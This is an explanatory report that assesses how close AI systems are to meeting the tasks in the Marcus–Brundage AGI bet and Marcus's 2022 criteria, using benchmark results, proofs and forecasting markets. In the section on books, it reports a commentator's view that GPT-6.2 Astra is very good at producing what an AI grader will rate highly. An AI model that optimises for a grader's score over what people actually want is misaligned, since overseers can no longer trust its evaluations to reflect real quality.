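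The task also rules out only "obvious" inventions, so an invented marriage would certainly matter but a wrong middle initial might not. Matching the newspaper's quality may be harder. Its obituary writers phone relatives and colleagues, and an AI that works only from published sources won't find a story that nobody has written down. On balance the task looks feasible in December 2026, but this is a judgement about how such a system would work, not a trial result.

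Invented court cases are easier to prevent. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a filing with cases that ChatGPT had made up. A simple program could have looked up every citation in a legal database and flagged the ones that didn't exist. Errors in describing real cases are harder to catch, but the wording of the bet covers only made-up cases. A misdescribed case would count against the brief's quality.

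The brief must also be cogent and persuasive, which a database can't check. Experienced lawyers could compare AI briefs with human ones from the same dispute, without knowing who wrote which. AI can probably do this task already, and the main reason to doubt it would be a poor result in such a comparison.

### New video games

The best evidence on games comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games first. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the people who completed it.

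ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from AI even after AI could finish the games.

Astra did this partly by writing itself compact notes in a kind of algebraic shorthand it made up as it went along. The notes recorded where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves it planned next. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see one of OpenAI's products build them. He still considered it an open question how robust the ability was.

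The scores depend heavily on what the model can remember during the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after each move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older history instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

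Astra's scores show the same effect. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard one. Other models also benefit. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.16% to 99.95% with the software described in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports in September exaggerated progress by comparing Astra's 99.9% in the adapted set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* lists the site's own launch coverage among them.

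In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). This was again with the adapted set-up. On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize has good reasons to keep a standard set-up, which compares every company's models on equal terms. But the higher scores are the relevant ones for the 2027 bet, because Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring. Keeping a model's reasoning barely counts as tailoring, since OpenAI does it in ordinary products such as ChatGPT. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than 2% of the computing budget for one task.

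A bigger problem for Brundage is the phrase "almost any new video game". The ARC-AGI-3 games are turn-based, always respond to a move in the same way and have fixed goals. A racing game or a shooter gives the player a fraction of a second to react. The commercial games that OpenAI lists for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show that it can play almost any new game either. It beat *Pokémon FireRed* using only what was on the screen, but that game is more than twenty years old and has many guides online. It also completed a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. That is much closer to what the bet requires, although the game is a sequel and also turn-based.

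AI has therefore probably completed the task for turn-based games. It would need similar results on a random sample of new releases, including fast-paced ones, before a judge could fairly say it can do this for "almost any" game.

### Books and screenplays

The bet calls for Pulitzer-calibre books, "fiction and non-fiction", with little or no human involvement, so one brilliant novel wouldn't be enough. Non-fiction may be harder for an AI, because prize-winning books often take years of interviews and archival research, and much of the archival material isn't online.

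Experts also disagree about what deserves the prize. In 2012 the Pulitzer jury nominated three works of fiction, and the board gave the award to none of them. The word "calibre" at least means that the AI only has to write at Pulitzer level in the panel's opinion, without winning a prize.

The generous budget helps less here than elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.7's near-perfect copy of the gotree program cost $251, so $1 million would pay for almost 4,000 attempts of that size. Lean can reject failed proofs, but no program can do the same for 4,000 novels, and if an editor reads them all and picks the best, that is human involvement. Another AI could pick, but Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what people want.

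The forecasting post *Hurtling through 2026* offers some evidence on a lower bar, which is whether AI can turn a one-paragraph prompt into either an original text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as the much-admired *Counterfeit Monkey*, or a visual novel decidedly better than *Long Live the Queen*. Two AI models that helped with the scoring, Sol and Fable, agreed that it clearly couldn't yet. A game needs more than good prose, and a single paragraph is far less help than ten person-weeks of preparation. Still, if AI can't match a good independent game, a Pulitzer-calibre book is probably some way off.

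Screenplays are shorter, at roughly 100 to 120 pages, and ten receive Oscar nominations each year. A panel could plausibly treat a nomination as the standard. It could mix AI scripts with unproduced ones by established writers and ask professional script readers to rank them. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, the director and screenwriter Paul Schrader thought in 2025 that the first AI feature film was only two years away, but a first film could have a very ordinary script.

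No AI book or screenplay seems to have reached either standard by December 2026. The tests described here would be cheap compared with the budget in the bet, so a company that thought its model could pass would have little reason not to run them.

### Scientific discoveries

This is probably the most promising of the three for Brundage because of the proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis in autumn 2026. In 2025 OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, so these proofs were bigger than it had expected for that year.

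It is unclear whether these proofs count. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but "Nobel-calibre" may describe the level of the work and not its field. Human involvement rules out at least the Riemann proof, because Levent Alpöge guided the approach. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a better claim on this point.

The requirement that discoveries be "paradigm-shifting" is the most serious obstacle. A new paradigm changes how scientists think about a subject, as relativity did, while both proofs settled questions that people had already asked. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, drew this distinction in 2025, when he said he wanted AI to come up with a new Riemann hypothesis, not just prove an existing conjecture. He thought this was three to five years away, which would be 2028 at the earliest, after Brundage's 2027 deadline.

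The judges would also have only a few months to decide. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was as important as it first seemed, and other laboratories need time to repeat experimental results. A panel that counted mathematics as science and cared more about difficulty than about new ideas might pass AI on this task today, but most panels probably wouldn't.

### Marcus's count: "approximately zero"

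Marcus made his first forecast about the tasks in 2025. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four by the end of that year, and added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. *2025 in AI predictions* rated this correct and commented that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. The forecast wasn't trivially safe, since bettors on Manifold at one point that year saw a 28% chance that some AI would solve more than four.

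On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society pointed out that neither had defined the term. Marcus replied to Huang within hours and referred to the ten tasks.

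Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The charge is unfair about the timing, since Marcus had committed to these tasks in 2024 with an opponent who was optimistic about AI. But several of the tasks do demand more than general intelligence. Almost nobody can write a Pulitzer-calibre novel, and people who can't are still generally intelligent. Eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI, as both men agreed, but fewer than eight would be only weak evidence against it.

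"Approximately zero" is right if a task counts only when somebody has publicly shown an AI doing it reliably and meeting every word of the description. No such demonstration exists for new films, new novels, bug-free code or 20 papers out of 20. Marcus was writing before some of the best evidence on code appeared in October.

But the bet asks what is feasible within a budget, and by that standard zero is too low. On the lenient reading, AI in December 2026 probably handles new novels, legal briefs, biographies and long programs. New films are less certain because the bet includes humour, which the film benchmarks barely test, and the video game task depends on how a judge reads "almost any". The proof task isn't feasible yet on the published results, since its pass mark requires a success rate per paper well above what anyone has shown. A sympathetic panel could count six tasks as met today,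 while a stricter one that still followed the feasibility rule might count only two or three.

To win, Brundage would need the judges to accept all six of those tasks, plus the proof task and one of the three that no AI has clearly achieved. Better models in 2027 could well complete the proof task.

### Brundage's position and the missing judges

Brundage has said much less about the ten tasks than Marcus has, and no tally of them from him has come to light. In 2025 he expected, "very roughly", that AI would be clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027, with "very big stuff" before then. He could be right about that and still lose the bet, because "most respects" might leave out novels and screenplays. He also forecast that year that AI capable of causing billions in damage or hundreds of deaths would arrive in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rated likely false.

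Brundage bet on fast progress, but in the published terms he doubts that such a pace is ideal and says there should be "brakes".

The terms require both men to agree on the judges, but don't name any or say what happens if the men can't agree. No judges had been publicly named by December 2026. The choice could easily decide the bet, since a panel of novelists and a panel of software engineers would probably disagree about what "calibre" and "bug-free" mean. Agreeing would have been easier in 2024, when neither man knew which tasks would be close. As 2027 goes on, each will have a better idea of how a particular judge would rule, and more reason to object.

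## Whether one system can meet three criteria, and what forecasters expect

In June 2024, Marcus added a note to his 2022 letter requiring anyone who meets three of the criteria to do so "with a single system", because "three separate systems would obviously not count as general". The note made the 2022 offer stricter on this point than the 2027 bet.

### A clarification or a new condition?

Marcus can fairly argue that he always meant one system had to meet three criteria. He asked for three successes to show the "general" part of AGI, and three specialised machines wouldn't show it. The term's history supports him. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that it became popular among computer scientists who disliked their field's focus on single tasks, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played. Three days after the letter,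 Wadhwa and Marcus wrote in Fortune that "it would have to clear at least three" of the benchmarks. That sounds like one system, although "it" could mean AI as a whole.

But the letter refers only to "AI", and Musk wins if he "or anyone else" beats three criteria. Read literally, that means one company's film system, another's proof system and a third's robot could together win him the bet. Barnett's summary question on Metaculus, which asks whether more than two of the achievements will come to pass, has no single-system rule either. Marcus added the rule two years after the letter, when AI had improved a great deal, and nobody on the other side agreed to it. The rule makes the criteria harder to meet, and in the month he added it, he publicly stood by his 2029 prediction and its criteria (Marcus (2024), in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*).

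Since nobody had accepted the offer, Marcus was free to change it. A judge should probably apply the single-system rule, because without it the bet is a weak test of generality. Forecasts made under the old wording shouldn't count as forecasts about a single system.

The rule is also a much smaller obstacle for Musk now than it would have been in 2022. GPT-3 handled only text then, and OpenAI had a separate model for images. The leading models of 2026 take in text, images and sound.

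### What counts as one system

The narrowest definition of one system is a single set of trained weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with no tools attached. Such a model can answer questions about a film or a novel placed in its context window. The definition works poorly for proofs, because a model that can't compile its Lean code rarely gets a proof right. People use tools too, so it would make little sense to deny them to AI.

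One model with tools is a better definition. It covers the best evidence on code, where a model worked in an empty folder with a terminal, as well as a model that searches a novel or chooses which parts of a film to watch. The judge would still have to specify the software around the model in advance, because GPT-6 Astra's results from ARC Prize depended heavily on that software. Giving the model Lean for proofs and a video player for films seems harmless, as long as no engineer rebuilds the whole agent between tasks.

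A product that passes work between models is harder to judge. A company could put three specialist systems behind one chat window, which would technically meet the rule but defeat its purpose. Users may not notice when a request for one model goes to another, as happened with Claude Fable 5 on ProgramBench. Metaculus's question on the first general AI, which Longterm Wiki copied in March 2026, requires a "unified" system that can explain its own reasoning and isn't just a set of specialised parts. A judge could apply that idea by questioning the product about its film answers and its proof in one conversation.

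A team of agents should count if every agent runs the same model, because extra copies add labour but no new kind of ability. The 16 Claude agents that wrote a C compiler would therefore count. The system that translated 20 optimization papers is harder to judge, because all its agents ran on GPT-5.6-Terra but its developers had arranged them in a sequence that only translates papers. Marcus and Brundage object in their own bet to a "completely bespoke system designed for a single task", but they would probably accept a general model inside a specialised routine.

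The cooking criterion doesn't fit any of the narrower definitions of "one system". Robots such as those running π0.7 depend on models trained to produce movements, and nobody has shown such a model explaining a novel or translating a proof. Google DeepMind's robot in the car plants ran on two models. Musk therefore needs three of the other four criteria, unless a judge accepts a product made of several models as one system.

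### The Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. A week later, the AGI Society compared the model with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. OpenAI had just published its Navier–Stokes result. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form that a computer could check.

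The AGI Society warned that abilities shown by several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. Its own comparison has the same problem, since the table's entry for Turing's imitation game is "prior GPT evidence", which comes from Astra's predecessors. According to the report, nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities.

The division of labour does little to weaken Musk's case under the 2022 offer, because finding new proofs isn't one of the five criteria. Astra did the part that is close to the fifth criterion, putting a proof into checkable form. The division matters more for the 2027 bet, which lists scientific discovery and proof translation as separate tasks. Using a different system for each may still be acceptable, since the terms exclude only completely separate systems for all ten tasks.

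### Which public model has the evidence?

No public model has published results on films, new novels, programs written from a description and translated proofs together. These are the most relevant results from the two companies with the strongest evidence:

| Task | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Film | GPT-6 Astra: 79.3% on hard questions about other kinds of video | Claude Fable 5.1: 71.5% on the same questions |
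| Novel | o1-preview: 67.4% of NoCha pairs | Claude Opus 4.8: 89.8% with the best search method |
| Code | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.2% of programs passed every test | Claude Opus 5: 67.7% |
| Proofs | GPT-6 Astra: 82% of 341 theorems | Claude: Fermat's Last Theorem, largely on its own |

GPT-6 Astra has direct evidence on proofs and indirect evidence on films. Its result on code with changing requirements was mixed, and it has no published result on new novels. Anthropic has good evidence on all four tasks, but only if a judge combines results from different versions of Claude. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 have no published result on any of the tests in the table.

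The newest models are unlikely to have lost these abilities, since they are general-purpose models from the same companies and none of the film, novel or code tests required a specialized model. On the lenient reading, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could probably meet three criteria alone. But this is an inference from their predecessors, and Marcus's rule requires one system that does the work.

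### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have long favoured Musk's side of the 2022 offer. Astral Codex Ten reported that they already leaned his way two weeks after the letter. The table uses Barnett's Metaculus questions for films, novels, proofs and the overall result, his later figure for cooking, and a Manifold market for code. A dash means the published forecast included no count.

| Question | Chance of success | Forecasters | Site and date |
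|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 99% | – | Metaculus, December 2024 |
| Novel | 99% | 402 | Metaculus, December 2024 |
| Cooking | 26% | 302 | Metaculus, 2025 |
| Code | 80% | 112 | Manifold, July 2025 |
| Proofs | 90% | – | Metaculus, December 2024 |
| More than two of the five | 96% | – | Metaculus, December 2024 |

The cooking figure is a median. The mean was 33.5%, so some forecasters were much more optimistic than most. The 12 traders on Manifold's copy of the cooking question put the chance at 24%. In April 2025, Manifold's traders were slightly less confident than Metaculus's forecasters about novels (96%, 116 traders) and proofs (82%, 97 traders).

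Forecasters were growing more confident about the expert tasks. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters put proofs at 83% and code at 88%, according to the figures beside Barnett's cooking question, which then stood at 27% with 296 forecasters. By autumn 2025, the code question had reached 95% with 237 forecasters, as listed beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (2023), while the cooking question had hardly moved.

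### Combining the five forecasts

On these figures, success at both films and novels is almost certain, so Musk needs only one more success to reach three. If the five results are independent, the chance that the other three all fail is 0.74 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0148.

- Both films and novels succeed, and at least one other: 0.9801 × 0.9852 ≈ 0.9656
- Only one of films and novels succeeds, and at least two others: 0.0198 × 0.7876 ≈ 0.0156
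- Both films and novels fail, and all three others succeed: 0.0001 × 0.1872 ≈ 0.00002

The total is about 98.1%, slightly above the 96% that Metaculus gave directly. With the newer 95% for code, it rises to 99.4%.

Assuming that the results are independent makes the total too high. A slowdown in AI would lower the chance of success on every task, and so would a judge who interpreted "reliably" very strictly. In the extreme case, AI never succeeds at a harder task without also succeeding at all the easier ones. The chance of three successes is then the chance of the third most likely one, proofs, which is 90%. The direct forecast of 96% lies between this figure and the total under independence, so it is consistent with moderately linked results.

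The resolution rules probably matter more. Manifold's 80% for code and 82% for proofs depend on its looser rules, so neither is a forecast about Marcus's exact wording. As a made-up example, if a strict judge left each of the four digital tasks with a 50% chance of success and cooking with 10%, the chance of three successes would fall to 35%.

The figures also come from two sites and different months, so they don't reflect the views of one group at one time. None of them accounts for the rule that a single system must meet the criteria. If three criteria are met, there may be a 90% chance that one system can do all three, which would reduce Metaculus's 96% to about 86%. The reduction could be smaller, given how general the leading models have become.

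Forecasts for AGI itself are much lower. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects figures from Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 55% chance of AGI before 2030. On Metaculus, the median forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033, from about 1,900 forecasters, with the middle half of the distribution between March 2029 and June 2041. That question requires one unified system and includes a robotics task. For a "weakly general" system, which has easier tests, the median was June 2028, from about 1,700 forecasters. Many forecasters evidently expect AI to meet three of Marcus's criteria but don't think this would amount to AGI.

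### Does the list favour Marcus because robots lag?

Musk could still win the bet without the kitchen task, which people often call unfair because robots are behind. Leaving cooking out of the calculation, so that AI needs three of the other four criteria, lowers the chance only from 98.1% to 97.5%.

A better version of the complaint is that the list asks more of AI than of a person, which is true in principle. A person who cooks competently can pass Marcus's test with the film, the novel and the kitchen. AI can't yet do the cooking, so its third success has to be code or proofs. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected in 2022 that most humans couldn't do those either. On Manifold, vluzko agreed that an average mathematics PhD couldn't translate an arbitrary proof, but didn't think the criterion unfair, because Marcus wasn't trying to match human abilities exactly. In practice the extra demand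 is only a small disadvantage for AI, since code and mathematics are among the things it does best.

Marcus has since helped develop a definition that, as Forrester pointed out, does not require a body. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models were weakest at storing long-term memories. Marcus's film and novel tasks hardly require this ability, because a model can keep the material in its context window, so the 2022 list is easier for AI in that respect.

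### Why the same forecasters backed Marcus in 2027

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the 2027 bet. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would meet more than two of the 2022 criteria, which would be a win for Musk. The forecasts are compatible because Brundage has two fewer years and a much harder list.

There is no known newer forecast for the 2027 bet itself. The closest substitutes are in AI Digest's June 2026 collection, which gave a 51% chance that AI would write a high-quality novel from a prompt by January 2028 and a 72% chance for a high-quality film script. Brundage has to meet higher standards than these, so the figures put his chances well below the 91% he needs to break even. But they may already be out of date. About five months before Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the same collection gave a 23% chance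 that Anthropic would solve a Millennium Prize problem by December 2026.

Even if an AI system clearly succeeded at the tasks, people might not agree that it was AGI. In September 2025, a Manifold market gave only a 19% chance that Marcus would say before 2030 that AGI had been achieved.
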